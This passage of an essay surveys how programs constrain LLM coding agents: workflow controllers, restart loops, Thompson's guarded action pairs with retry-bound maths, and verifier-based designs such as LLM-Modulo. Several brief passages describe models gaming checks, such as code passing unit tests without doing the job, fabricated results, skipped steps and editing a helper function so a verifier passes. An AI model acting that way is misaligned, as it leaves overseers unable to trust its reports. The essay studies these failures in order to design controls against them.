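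The result was much weaker for coding, which Vatsa and Eiers tested by running a Qwen agent on issues from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The hard part of this work is writing the patch, and the controller could decide only 15% to 22% of the turns, mostly repeat runs of a test. The best version solved the issue in 19 of 63 runs, against 14 for the agent alone, but the difference was not significant. The agent also solved 19 with a one-line rule that stopped it at its first passing test. When the controller only suggested stopping, the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

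### A whole agent as one step

A step in a program can be a complete ReAct loop, with its own tools, that returns when the model stops. For the date parser, the program could run the failing test, start an agent and tell it to make the tests pass, then run all the tests itself and open the pull request. The agent could discover the importer without the program having a "find callers" branch.

The software architect Chris Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, calls this design a sandwich. The top slice is a Python program that works through a written plan one task at a time. Before each task, it waits for continuous integration (CI), the shared server that tests every pushed change, and has the agent fix any failure. The filling is the agent, Claude Code, which the program calls to implement a task, fix a failed CI run, answer comments on a pull request or commit changes.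 The bottom slice is the deterministic tools the agent uses, such as `git` and the test runner. Richardson says that a single prompt containing the whole procedure was unreliable because the agent sometimes stopped partway through the plan. One of the tools could be a program that calls a model, so the pattern can repeat at every level.

The program controls only what happens between its calls to the agent. In Richardson's design, the agent runs the tests and commits the changes within its own step, so it may commit work that fails. The program detects the failure on the next pass, when it checks the CI result. To detect it sooner, a designer has to move the test run into the program.

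The payments company Stripe runs a system of this kind at scale. Its two-part engineering report, *Minions*, describes agents that work unsupervised on isolated machines with no access to production systems. Tasks come from sources such as Slack threads, bug reports and feature requests, according to InfoQ (2026). The second part of the report explains that a program called a blueprint directs each run. Some of its steps, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", are agent loops, while others, such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes", don't use a model.

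The blueprint also limits retries. After the first push, CI runs the relevant tests from more than three million, and the program applies any available automatic fixes. Failures that have no automatic fix go back to the agent once. After the second push and test run, the branch goes to a person whether or not it passes. Stripe explains that CI runs take time and cost money, and that further rounds bring diminishing returns. For some migrations too irregular for a script, teams write their own blueprints, in which the model works on the files directly but code sets the order of the steps.

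Stripe reports that it merges more than 1,300 pull requests produced this way each week, all with human review and none with human-written code. It credits "putting LLMs into contained boxes" with making the system more reliable. The figure shows that the design is practical at a large company, but not how many runs people discard, how difficult the tasks are, or how the same agent would perform without a blueprint.

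### Loops that restart the agent

The simplest outer program starts the same agent again and again. In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line shell loop that gives Claude Code a file of instructions and restarts it with the same file whenever it finishes. The agent starts each run with an empty history and relies on the project's files for a record of earlier progress.

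*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) traces how this became a product feature. Claude Code added a `/loop` command in March 2026, Codex added goals in April, and Claude Code added a `/goal` command in May. In June Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said "My job is to write loops", and the engineer Addy Osmani named the practice loop engineering. A loop of this kind may start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a failed build.

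An outer loop may control very little. Huntley's only starts another run. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt at intervals, and `/goal` continues until a condition such as "all tests pass" is true. Osmani explains that a separate small model judges after each turn whether the condition holds. This keeps the model that wrote the code from grading its own work, but a model's sampled output still determines when the job ends.

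Many published loops use firmer checks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classifies 50 loops from a public library. The main check was a deterministic test or a fixed rule in 35 of them, a model's judgement in 11 and a person's approval in one. The remaining three relied on slower evidence, such as the outcome of a deployment. These counts show how people design loops but don't measure how well the loops perform.

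Lulla and colleagues found agent loops in only 217 of 36,710 open-source repositories (0.6%), though their search would miss loops that leave no trace in a repository. They found no systematic evidence for the benefits that practitioners claim. Practitioners also report problems, including endless cycles of fixes, checks that approve everything, and one loop that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours.

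In *The Coming Loop*, software engineer Armin Ronacher reports that loops worked well for porting a library to another programming language, and he considers them well suited to performance experiments and security scans. He has had little success using them for code that he wants to keep. In his experience, models tend to respond to each failure by adding another local safeguard, and these accumulate with each pass of the loop until the code is hard to understand. He also observes that Claude Code increasingly writes whole workflows for its experiments and then runs them. Code still fixes the order of the steps, but unlike the migration script, this code may run before anyone has read it.

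## The model is treated as part of the environment

In the previous section's program for the date parser, the model selected the next stage, so sampled text still influenced the order of the steps. Thompson's design, published in December 2025, does not allow this. The model returns text, a deterministic guard checks it, and only the guard's result can move the workflow forward. Thompson describes the model as part of the agent's environment, next to the repository and the test runner, and reserves the word "agent" for the program that decides what to do next.

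Treating the model as part of the environment combines a claim about what to call the model with a rule about who may change the state of the job. Some developers have adopted the rule without calling the model part of the environment.

### Why Thompson puts the model outside the agent

Thompson complains that current coding agents blur the line between the model and the agent, and let the model make decisions that ordinary code should make. The resulting failures include invented syntax and code that passes the unit tests without doing the job.

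The argument for treating the model as part of the environment defines an agent as only what its control policy can modify, where the control policy is whatever selects the next action. During a run, the policy cannot modify the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine the probability of each token. The model is therefore outside the agent, and its outputs are percepts, the textbook term for what an agent perceives. On this view, asking the model for a patch is like running a command, because in both cases the program chooses the input and then has to read the output to find out what it is.

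This resembles Sutton and Barto's convention that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. But fixed weights alone do not make the model part of the environment. The code of Thompson's workflow program is also fixed during a run, so a strict reading of the convention would put the controller in the environment too. Under the same reading, a chess program with fixed rules for choosing moves would contain no agent. In a ReAct loop, the model is the control policy and can choose actions although it cannot alter its own weights.

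Sutton and Barto avoid this difficulty by first identifying the decision maker and then drawing the boundary around it. Thompson's conclusion is reasonable in the same way if the designer has already given the decisions to a program, because the program then consults the model but cannot control it. But the conclusion is not a separate reason to give the decisions to a program.

Other projects apply similar rules under different names. *StateGate* (2026) keeps two records of progress. The model writes its own estimate to a "claimed" state, and an orchestrator program maintains an "authoritative" state that the model cannot write to. Before the job can enter its next stage, a gate checks the authoritative state. If the check fails, the job rolls back with a list of what is missing, and it stops after a set number of retries. Like Thompson's design, *StateGate* is meant to prevent fabricated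 results and skipped steps, but it still calls the model the agent.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes agents as functions that use the language model as a tool. An agent may consult the model, "or any other tool", before deciding whether to propose an action. The surrounding program then allows a change to the shared state only if every invariant (a condition that must always hold) would still be true afterwards.

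A fourth proposal, *Learning to Prompt in Unknown Environments*, also calls the model an environment but doesn't adopt Thompson's rule. It describes an external controller that treats the model as a black box, estimates its hidden state and learns by trial and error which prompts get good results. Thompson's controller instead follows a workflow written in advance. Placing the model in the environment therefore doesn't commit a designer to guards or to a fixed order of steps.

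### What the rule does without the name

Under Thompson's rule, the next state of the workflow depends only on the current state and the guard's result. The model cannot skip the tests, declare the job finished or open the pull request early, because none of its text is an instruction to the workflow. Anyone can also calculate the maximum number of attempts before the run.

The program in the previous section does not fully meet this rule, because the model could choose "give up" after a single failed patch. Under Thompson's rule, the workflow would use all its allowed attempts before giving up. But the model could then no longer pass on useful judgements, such as that the task is impossible as described, unless the designer added a step with a guard that can check such a claim.

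### CFEngine and Promise Theory

Thompson takes the idea of controlling something unpredictable with fixed rules partly from Mark Burgess, and thanks him in the paper for guidance on the formal parts. In the 1990s Burgess created CFEngine, which keeps large numbers of computers correctly configured. An administrator describes the state each machine should be in, such as which files must exist and who may read them. Each time CFEngine runs, it compares the machine with the description and changes whatever differs, regardless of how the difference arose.

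Burgess later developed Promise Theory, which describes a system as a set of independent parts. Each part can make promises only about its own behaviour, and whoever relies on a promise has to check whether it was kept. The theory suits a language model well because the program can prompt the model for a patch that passes the tests but cannot make it produce one, so the program checks every patch it receives.

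The comparison with CFEngine is less exact for repairs. CFEngine's repairs are ordinary code, so a correct repair rule brings a machine to the desired state and then leaves it there. A model samples each patch, so the second patch may break something that the first got right. Unlike CFEngine, Thompson therefore needs an assumption about how often the model succeeds.

### The workflow state and the action pair

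Thompson separates two kinds of state. The workflow state, s_w, is a small list of true and false values that records which guards have passed, and the program can read all of it. The environment state, s_env, can contain any text, and holds the current artifact and the context, which is everything the program will put in the next prompt.

A step in the workflow is an action pair, so called because it joins generation to checking. The formal version has three parts:

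- a precondition ρ, which says what the workflow state must be before the step may begin;
- a generator a_gen, which calls the model with the context and returns an artifact;
- a guard G, which examines the artifact and returns pass or fail, together with feedback such as an error message.

The program always runs the generator and the guard together, so no unchecked artifact can reach the next step. Two transitions are possible. If the guard passes, the workflow advances: the program marks the step as done and goes on to any step whose precondition is now true. If the guard fails, the program refines the context by adding the feedback, leaves the workflow state as it was, and calls the generator again. In pseudocode, one step looks like this:

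```
failures = 0
while failures < R_max:
    artifact = model(context)
    passed, feedback = guard(artifact, context)
    if passed:
        mark this step as done       # advance
        return artifact
    context = context + feedback     # refine
    failures = failures + 1
stop and report failure
```

With N guards there are 2^N combinations of true and false, but a workflow that takes its steps in a fixed order can reach only N + 1 of them. A workflow with five steps and a limit of nine attempts per step makes at most 45 calls to the generator. Because the number of states and attempts is finite, a program can search beforehand for a sequence of passes that leads to the goal. The search can't predict whether the model's work will pass those guards.

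The date parser example shows both transitions. Suppose the program has already run the failing test and searched for uses of `parse_date`, and the program's author decided to put into the context every file the search finds.

| Moment | Workflow state | Artifact | Context for the next call | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | Test failure reproduced; patch not accepted | None | The request, the failing test, the documentation, `dates.py` and `import_orders.py` | None |
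| After the first attempt | Unchanged; one failure counted | A patch that makes `dates.py` read the day first | The same, plus the error from the tests for `import_orders.py` | Refine |
| After the second attempt | Patch accepted | A patch that also gives the supplier's files their own date format | No further call needed | Advance |

The step that pushes the branch has "patch accepted" as its precondition, so it cannot run after the first attempt. Ordinary code pushes the branch, so the model cannot choose the wrong one.

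This trace depends on `import_orders.py` being in the context from the start, because the model has no tool for opening files and the refine transition adds only what the guard returns. The author could add an earlier step in which the model lists the files it needs. A guard can check that those files exist, but it is hard to write one that checks whether they are the right files.

Thompson also proposes an optional fourth part, a coach, which is a second model call that turns the error message into advice for the next attempt. The guard still determines whether the artifact passes, so bad advice can waste attempts but cannot get a faulty patch accepted. The paper's experiments do not include the coach.

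### What a guard can decide

Thompson lists 29 guards that a software project might use. Some are simple, such as checking that the code parses or that a file is inside the project folder. Others run type checkers and tests, or enforce structural rules, such as never importing database code into the code for business rules. Several require a person's approval, because no program can check whether a description of the business is accurate.

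The formal results assume that a guard always gives the same answer for the same artifact and context, but real tests sometimes don't. A test that reads today's date or contacts another server can give different results at different times, and code that runs close to a time limit can pass on a fast machine but fail on a slow one. The workflow state then depends on chance again, even though a program controls every transition.

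Many practical guards check that a step took place, not that it was done well. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding system that works through numbered phases. One phase cannot end until the log shows that the required subtasks were delegated to other agents, and on medium and large jobs the first phase cannot end without a log entry for a specification reviewer. These guards stop the model from skipping the review, but a careless review would still pass. The security check is stricter because the scan must come back clean whenever a phase has written files.

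For older software with no tests, Thompson suggests having the model write tests and a guard accept only those that the existing code passes. The accepted tests catch unintended changes in later work, but Thompson notes that they also record existing bugs as correct behavior. A test produced this way for the date parser, for example, would require 4 March.

Whether enforcing a rule helps depends on whether the recorded state contains enough information to apply it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested this with artificial project tasks. Enforcement helped when failures were frequent and the program could detect them from its recorded state. It made no difference when such failures were rare, and it could do harm when the right action depended on a judgement that could not be made from the state alone. The gate also refused correct actions when the program's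 record was wrong. In the date-parser workflow, for example, if an outdated test still required the month first, the guard would reject every correct patch until the attempts ran out.

### How many attempts a workflow needs

Thompson's main mathematical result concerns the chance that a step uses up all its attempts. Let ε be the smallest probability that an attempt passes the guard. A single attempt then fails with a probability of at most 1 − ε. If the same limit applies to every attempt, whatever happened before it, the probability that R attempts all fail is at most

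(1 − ε)^R.

When ε is 0.5, four attempts all fail at most 6.25% of the time. As R grows, this number approaches zero.

A workflow with K steps in sequence needs every step to pass. Each step passes within R attempts with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^R, so all K steps pass with a probability of at least that number to the power K. To make sure this reaches a target δ, a designer sets

(1 − (1 − ε)^R)^K ≥ δ.

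Taking the K-th root and rearranging gives (1 − ε)^R ≤ 1 − δ^(1/K). The last step is to take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

R ≥ ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε).

Suppose a five-step workflow should finish 99% of the time. Each step must then pass with a probability of 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, which leaves a failure probability of 0.00201, whose natural logarithm is −6.21. If ε is 0.5, dividing by ln(0.5) gives 8.96, so the designer needs to allow nine attempts per step. If ε is 0.1, dividing by ln(0.9) gives 58.9, so the limit is 59.

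Most runs would use far fewer attempts. On average, a step takes about two when the pass rate is 0.5 and about ten when it is 0.1. ε matters most, while adding steps has only a moderate effect. At these pass rates, a workflow of 50 steps needs limits of 13 and 81 attempts, moderately higher than for five steps.

#### The assumption behind the formula

The assumption that the model has the same minimum pass rate in every context is strong, because it must hold for the hardest step of the workflow and for every prompt that has grown through a series of failures. A model that misreads an error message may keep making the same mistake, so its pass rate in that context could be close to zero even if it usually succeeds on the first attempt.

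The average pass rate cannot replace the minimum in the formula. If a model passes 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, its average is 50%. With that average, the formula gives only a 0.2% chance that nine attempts all fail. But each harder task has a 0.9^9, or 39%, chance of failing all nine, so about 19% of all tasks would remain unsolved.

A similar shortfall appears in real software repair. *FC-SWE* (2026) gave a small Qwen model, trained to recover from failed attempts, two tries at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 41.7% on the first try. If it had solved the remaining tasks at the same rate on the second, its total would have been 66%, but it solved only 19.0% of them and finished with 52.8%. Without that training, the model solved 27.9% of the tasks on the first try and 11.6% of the remainder on the second. Part of the drop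 is unavoidable because the tasks left for the second try are harder on average. The figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the harder tasks and how much from the way the model handles its own failure.

Thompson considers the formula conservative because each failure adds useful feedback to the context, so later attempts should usually do better than earlier ones. That can be true of a single task on which the error message points to the fault. But Thompson also acknowledges that accumulated error messages can fill the context and make the model perform worse, which counts against the limit the formula describes as R grows. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a different mathematical model of retrying with feedback. It finds that even a language model that learned ideally from each failure would fall short of the best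 result by an amount the paper calls irreducible. That result also rests on idealised assumptions, and the paper recommends reading it as a qualitative description of real models.

#### Passing is not the same as being correct

Thompson calls the result about growing R "asymptotic soundness", but it concerns only whether some artifact eventually passes and does not make the guard itself sound.

With an unsound guard, more attempts can do harm. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct patch, a 2% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes anyway, and an 88% chance of failing. With a single attempt, 2% of jobs end with a wrong patch and 88% end with a reported failure. If the system retries until nearly every job passes, about 83% of jobs end with a correct patch and 17% with a wrong one. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is the same in both cases, but jobs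 that would have ended with a reported failure now end with either a correct patch or a wrong one that appears correct. Thompson accepts that the system is only as reliable as its guards.

### Thirteen small models on three tasks

Thompson tested a single action pair on three programming tasks. The first was an LRU cache, a store with limited space that discards the item that has gone unused the longest. Training data contains many examples of it. The second was a template engine, which inserts values into text and has no single standard implementation. The third was a password validator whose rules include a calculation with prime numbers.

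Thompson tested thirteen small models to find out whether a surrounding structure could make up for their size. The models had 1.3 to 15 billion parameters and ran in compressed versions on one workstation. Each had 50 trials per task in each of two conditions. In the first, the model had one attempt. In the second, a guard ran unit tests on the model's code with a time limit of 60 seconds and returned failed attempts to the model with the error message, for up to three retries.

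The guarded condition did better in most cases, often by a wide margin. On the LRU cache, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 48% to 98%, and on the template engine, Yi-Coder 9B rose from 56% to 98%. StarCoder2 15B gained the most, rising from 0% to 66% on the password validator. The smallest model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, never passed the cache or password task in either condition. Thompson calls the model unqualified for those tasks, meaning that ε is effectively zero, and notes that a model can be qualified for one task and not for another.

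This kind of gain is hard to interpret because one condition allowed more attempts than the other. Someone allowed four attempts will pass more often than someone allowed one, even if they learn nothing between attempts. Thompson tested the gains for statistical significance, but that test also compares the guarded runs with a single attempt.

#### Comparison with independent retries

A calculation separates the two effects. If a model passes on its first attempt with probability p, and each later attempt is independent with the same probability, it passes within four attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^4. Thompson's trials suit this calculation because every trial of a task uses the same task description. The harder-tasks problem in *FC-SWE* does not arise, and a designer could get independent attempts by discarding each failure and sending the original prompt again. The predictions in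 the table below are calculated from Thompson's first-attempt rates, and Thompson does not report them.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Four independent attempts (predicted) | Guarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | Template engine | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | LRU cache | 48% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Template engine | 8% | 28% | 42% |
| Granite-Code 3B | Password validator | 36% | 83% | 80% |
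| Granite-Code 8B | Template engine | 50% | 94% | 76% |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B | Password validator | 24% | 67% | 36% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B | LRU cache | 60% | 97% | 58% |
| StarCoder2 15B | Password validator | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Thompson reports an exact first-attempt rate above zero for 29 combinations of model and task. In 25 of these, the guarded result is within eight points of the prediction for four independent attempts. Repetition alone would therefore have produced about the same improvement in most cases. But many of these combinations have predictions near 100%, which leaves little room for feedback to show any benefit.

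In the other four, feedback seems to have helped once and hurt three times. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B did better than predicted on the template engine. Granite-Code 8B, Yi-Coder 1.5B and Phi4-Mini did worse, and Phi4-Mini's guarded runs passed no more often than single attempts. Thompson suggests that Phi4-Mini may have fitted its code too closely to the feedback or followed instructions less well while correcting errors. Either would contradict the assumption that later attempts are at least as likely to pass as the first.

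With only 50 trials, chance explains some of these differences. Granite-Code 8B's first-attempt rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from 36% to 64%. Even a true rate of 36% would predict 83% after four attempts, above the 76% observed, though the observed figure also has a margin of error. The gaps for Yi-Coder 1.5B and Phi4-Mini are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The paper also presents the guarded loop as using less compute than sampling several answers. It estimates that qualified models use 1.2 to 1.6 times the compute of a single attempt on average, against five times for a strategy that always generates five answers. But a designer with a deterministic test can stop sampling as soon as one answer passes. At a first-attempt success rate of 60%, independent retries with a limit of four would take about 1.6 attempts on average. Most of the saving comes from stopping early,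 which works with or without feedback.

#### Three attempts or four

The comparison depends on how many attempts the guarded runs had, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its algorithm allows another attempt only while the number of failures is below the retry limit, so a limit of three gives three attempts. Yet models that never passed averaged as many as 3.94 "retries" per run, which is impossible with three attempts. The figure makes sense if the limit allows three retries after the first attempt and the tables count every failed attempt, including the first. A separate two-step experiment fits this reading, since models that never finished its hardest task used an average of 5.0 attempts, one for the first step and four for the second.

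If the limit was really three attempts, the predicted rates would fall slightly and feedback would look a little more useful. The predictions would be 94% for StarCoder2 on the template engine, 94% for Phi4-Mini on the cache, and 88% for Granite-Code 8B on the template engine. The last two would still be well above the observed rates.

#### The gain from 0% to 66%

StarCoder2's result on the password validator is the only one for which independent retries would be expected to produce no successes. If the model's first attempts always contain the same mistake, and the error message identifies it, feedback could let the model succeed often where it would otherwise always fail. This would be good evidence for guards that return an explanation with their verdict.

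The number of retries casts doubt on the 0% first-attempt pass rate. Thompson reports an average of 0.84 retries per run, or 42 across 50 runs. If none of the 33 runs that passed did so on the first attempt, each needed at least one retry. That leaves at most nine retries for the 17 runs that failed, although a run that used all its attempts should have had three or four.

One possible explanation is that many of the failed runs ended early, after a crash or an answer the harness could not read. Phi4-Mini's runs on the same task support this, because all 50 failed with an average of only 2.18 retries. Another is that some of StarCoder2's guarded runs passed on the first attempt, in which case the two conditions differed in something besides the retries and the 0% is not a fair baseline. The reported averages don't show which explanation is correct. The paper mentions corrupted logs for another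 model on this task, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, and omits that model's result.

#### What the experiment compares

In both conditions, the model writes one piece of code, and a program decides whether to run it, test it and ask again or stop. The experiment therefore measures the effect of retries with feedback but doesn't show where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. A test of the boundary would compare a ReAct loop with a guarded workflow, using the same model, tests and number of attempts. A third condition with fresh retries and no error messages would show how much the feedback contributes.

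The tasks also have too few steps to show much about control flow. In Thompson's only multi-step experiment, the model writes the tests as well as the code, which introduces a different source of error.

Thompson tested no frontier model, and these tasks would probably be too easy for one. With a single attempt, Phi4 14B, one of the larger models in the experiment, passed the cache task every time and the password task 98% of the time. *StateM* (2026) later applied guards to a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, by wrapping it in a set of states with checked transitions. It ran the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On a task to set up a web server that publishes files from a Git repository, the model failed all five trials alone and passed all five with the guarded states. It could configure every component, but without the guards it did not reliably check that the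 whole system still worked at the end. *StateM* presents this as one of its representative improvements, so the size of the gain is not typical of the benchmark. The model still chooses its own actions within each state, so the design falls somewhere between a ReAct loop and Thompson's workflow.

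## The model proposes and a sound verifier accepts or rejects

Thompson's guards determine both whether an artifact passes and when the job moves on. A designer can keep the strict check but leave the order of the steps open. The model can then produce a patch in any way, as long as a verifier accepts it before it leaves the system. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued for this arrangement in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It argued that language models can't plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at guessing plans that other software can check. It named the combination LLM-Modulo.

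### A bank of critics

The model reads the problem and proposes a plan. Several critics, which are separate programs, each check the plan for a different kind of fault. A controller collects the faults they find and adds them to the next prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

Hard critics check correctness, for example whether the plan stays within a budget. For problems written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks, the program VAL can check that each action is possible when it is taken and that the plan reaches the goal. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and a language model can do this. People help to write the rules of a domain once and to complete each problem statement, but they don't take part in the loop of proposing and checking plans, partly because someone who keeps prompting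 a model can steer it to the answer without noticing.

The system's soundness comes from the hard critics, because it outputs a plan only if they accept it. If they are sound and together cover every requirement, the system would never output a wrong plan even if the generator produced random text, though it would almost never output a correct one either. A correct plan comes out only if the model produces it, so completeness depends on the generator and on the critics not rejecting correct plans.

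In an early experiment with VAL, the model solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement. It solved about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems by renaming the objects and actions. VAL's approval guaranteed that a plan was valid in both cases, but the model rarely produced a valid plan for the disguised problems.

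LLM-Modulo requires a sound verifier to accept or reject each plan, but it specifies little about how to search for plans. The generator could be a single model call, a ReAct loop that runs for hours or a workflow like Thompson's.

### Travel plans and schedules in 2024

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the framework on 180 travel requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark and on the three parts of another benchmark, Natural Plan. They compared a single answer with up to ten rounds of criticism:

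| Task | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so the model had up to ten attempts to pass the same program that graded it. Some of the gain therefore comes from repeated attempts, as in Thompson's experiment. The criticism also helped. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o mini did consistently worse when it was told only that its answer was wrong than when it was given all the errors. Giving it only the first error worked about as well as giving it all of them.

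Gains on the hardest problems depended on the task. With critics, GPT-4o went from 50 to 75 correct answers on the 100 hardest calendar problems and from 8 to 19 on the 100 hardest meeting problems. It planned none of the 200 ten-city trips correctly when it gave a single answer, and only six with critics.

Gundawar and colleagues say that every solution the system returns is guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only what the critics check. In meeting planning, the task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only that each meeting is feasible. A plan to meet two friends would pass even if it were possible to meet five. The original evaluation code for calendar scheduling was incomplete, meaning that it rejected some correct answers, because it accepted only one stored answer per problem even when there were several. Gundawar and colleagues changed it to accept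 every valid time.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, repeated the exercise with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering:

| Task | One answer | With verifier | Cost, one answer | Cost with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 110 hard problems | 23.65% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 55 problems | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
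| Graph colouring, 50 hard problems | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| TravelPlanner, 180 requests | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, 200 ten-city trips | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

o1-preview was also tested on 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution. It identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. A verifier would reject those plans, but rejecting one plan after another doesn't prove that no valid plan exists.

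Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every problem in the standard Blocksworld and Logistics sets in about 0.12 seconds each. Where such a solver exists, there is little reason to use a language model to propose solutions. Kambhampati and colleagues note that automated programming has no ready-made solver, and that researchers in that field have stuck to loops in which a model proposes and a verifier checks.

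### Current models without a verifier

Some newer models now do well on these tests unaided. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave two of them tasks from PlanBench, the planning benchmark that includes Mystery Blocksworld, and from Natural Plan:

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: depots | 21.3% | 99.2% |
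| PlanBench: logistics | 49.3% | 96.8% |
| PlanBench: Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 97.0% |
| PlanBench: disguised logistics | 7.3% | 97.5% |
| Natural Plan: calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Natural Plan: meeting planning | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Natural Plan: trip planning | 5.3% | 98.4% |

These figures are approximate. Each is an average of three runs of 50 problems, and another model, GPT-5 mini, marked the answers. When it marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for one task varied by 12 points. The reference answers for trip planning also count a travel day as a day in both cities, which some models interpret differently. Even so, GPT-5.4 clearly benefited on PlanBench from translating the problems into PDDL for an ordinary planner to solve. With this method, it scored 90% on depots and 100% on the other three tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did not improve with the same method.

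*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used stricter marking and much harder problems. Its 360 new tasks include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks (PlanBench has at most five), and it checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks without tools, compared with 234 for the best classical planner and 205 for GPT-5. When every name was replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

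The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. The argument for a verifier holds up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the tasks, and without a program like VAL, a user could not tell which of its plans to trust.

Travel planning has improved less evenly. *TriFlow* (2025) raised GPT-4o's score on the same 180 TravelPlanner requests to 91.1% with a staged pipeline and up to eight rounds of refinement. On a different test, *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 tasks. Its plans were physically possible 86.3% of the time but met all the traveller's stated and implied needs only 50.7% of the time. Implied needs are also hard to build into a critic, because someone has to notice them first.

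### What acceptance proves about code

Programmers already have many verifiers. The table orders them roughly by how much a program's acceptance proves:

| Verifier | What acceptance proves | A wrong `parse_date` that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar of the programming language | One that returns the word "hello" |
| Type checker | Values have the kinds that the code declares, as far as the type system covers them | One that returns a date but reads the month first |
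| Test suite | The code gave the expected results on the tested inputs | One that fails on 29 February, if no test uses that date |
| Bounded model checker | The code meets the specification for every input and run up to a set size | One that fails only on text longer than the limit |
| Proof checker | The code meets the specification for every permitted input | One that meets a mistaken specification |

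The order is rough because a type checker covers every input but checks only a weak requirement, while a test can check the exact answer for a single input. A project normally needs both. A verifier can also be sound for the narrow property it checks but unsound for the one the user cares about. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests among the hard critics, but passing them guarantees correct behaviour only on the inputs tested.

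A written property can cover far more inputs than a list of examples. Suppose the date project has a second function, `format_date`, that correctly writes a date with the day first. Formatting a date and parsing the result should then give back the same date, and a program can check this for every date from 1900 to 2099:

```
for date in all_dates(1900, 2099):
    if parse_date(format_date(date)) != date:
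        reject and report date
accept
```

A run could go like this:

| Candidate | Verdict | Reported to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The original code, which reads the month first | Reject | 2 January 1900 became 1 February 1900 |
| Reads the day first, but keeps only the last two digits of the year and adds 2000 | Reject | 1 January 1900 became 1 January 2000 |
| Reads the day first and the whole year | Accept | Nothing |

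The second candidate would have passed the project's failing test, which uses a date in 2026. The original code gets 12 dates a year right by accident, because dates such as 1 January and 2 February stay the same when the day and month are swapped. A test that used one of those dates would have missed the bug.

Acceptance depends on `format_date`, so the verifier must use a copy that the model can't edit. Otherwise, the model could satisfy the property by making `format_date` write the month first, which would leave both functions wrong. The property also doesn't cover text that `format_date` never produces, such as "31/02/2026", or the supplier's files in `import_orders.py`, so the project's other tests still have to run.

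### From a specification to a checked proof

When a function has too many inputs to try one by one, only a proof can cover them all. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as a specification, an implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer adds hints to the code, and the tool passes the resulting logical conditions to an automatic solver. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the programmer or model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

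*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses Lean. A Rust function must reverse the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321, and return 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits.

**Specification.** This defines the right answer without regard to speed or the limits of machine numbers. In simplified form, for numbers that aren't negative:

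```
expected(x, so_far):
    if x is 0: return so_far
    next = so_far * 10 + last_digit(x)
    if next does not fit: return 0
    return expected(x without its last digit, next)
```

The Rust function uses a loop with two variables, `cur` for the digits still to process and `res` for the digits already reversed. For 123, the pair `(cur, res)` starts at (123, 0) and becomes (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). A translator turns this function into Lean, where an overflow counts as a failure.

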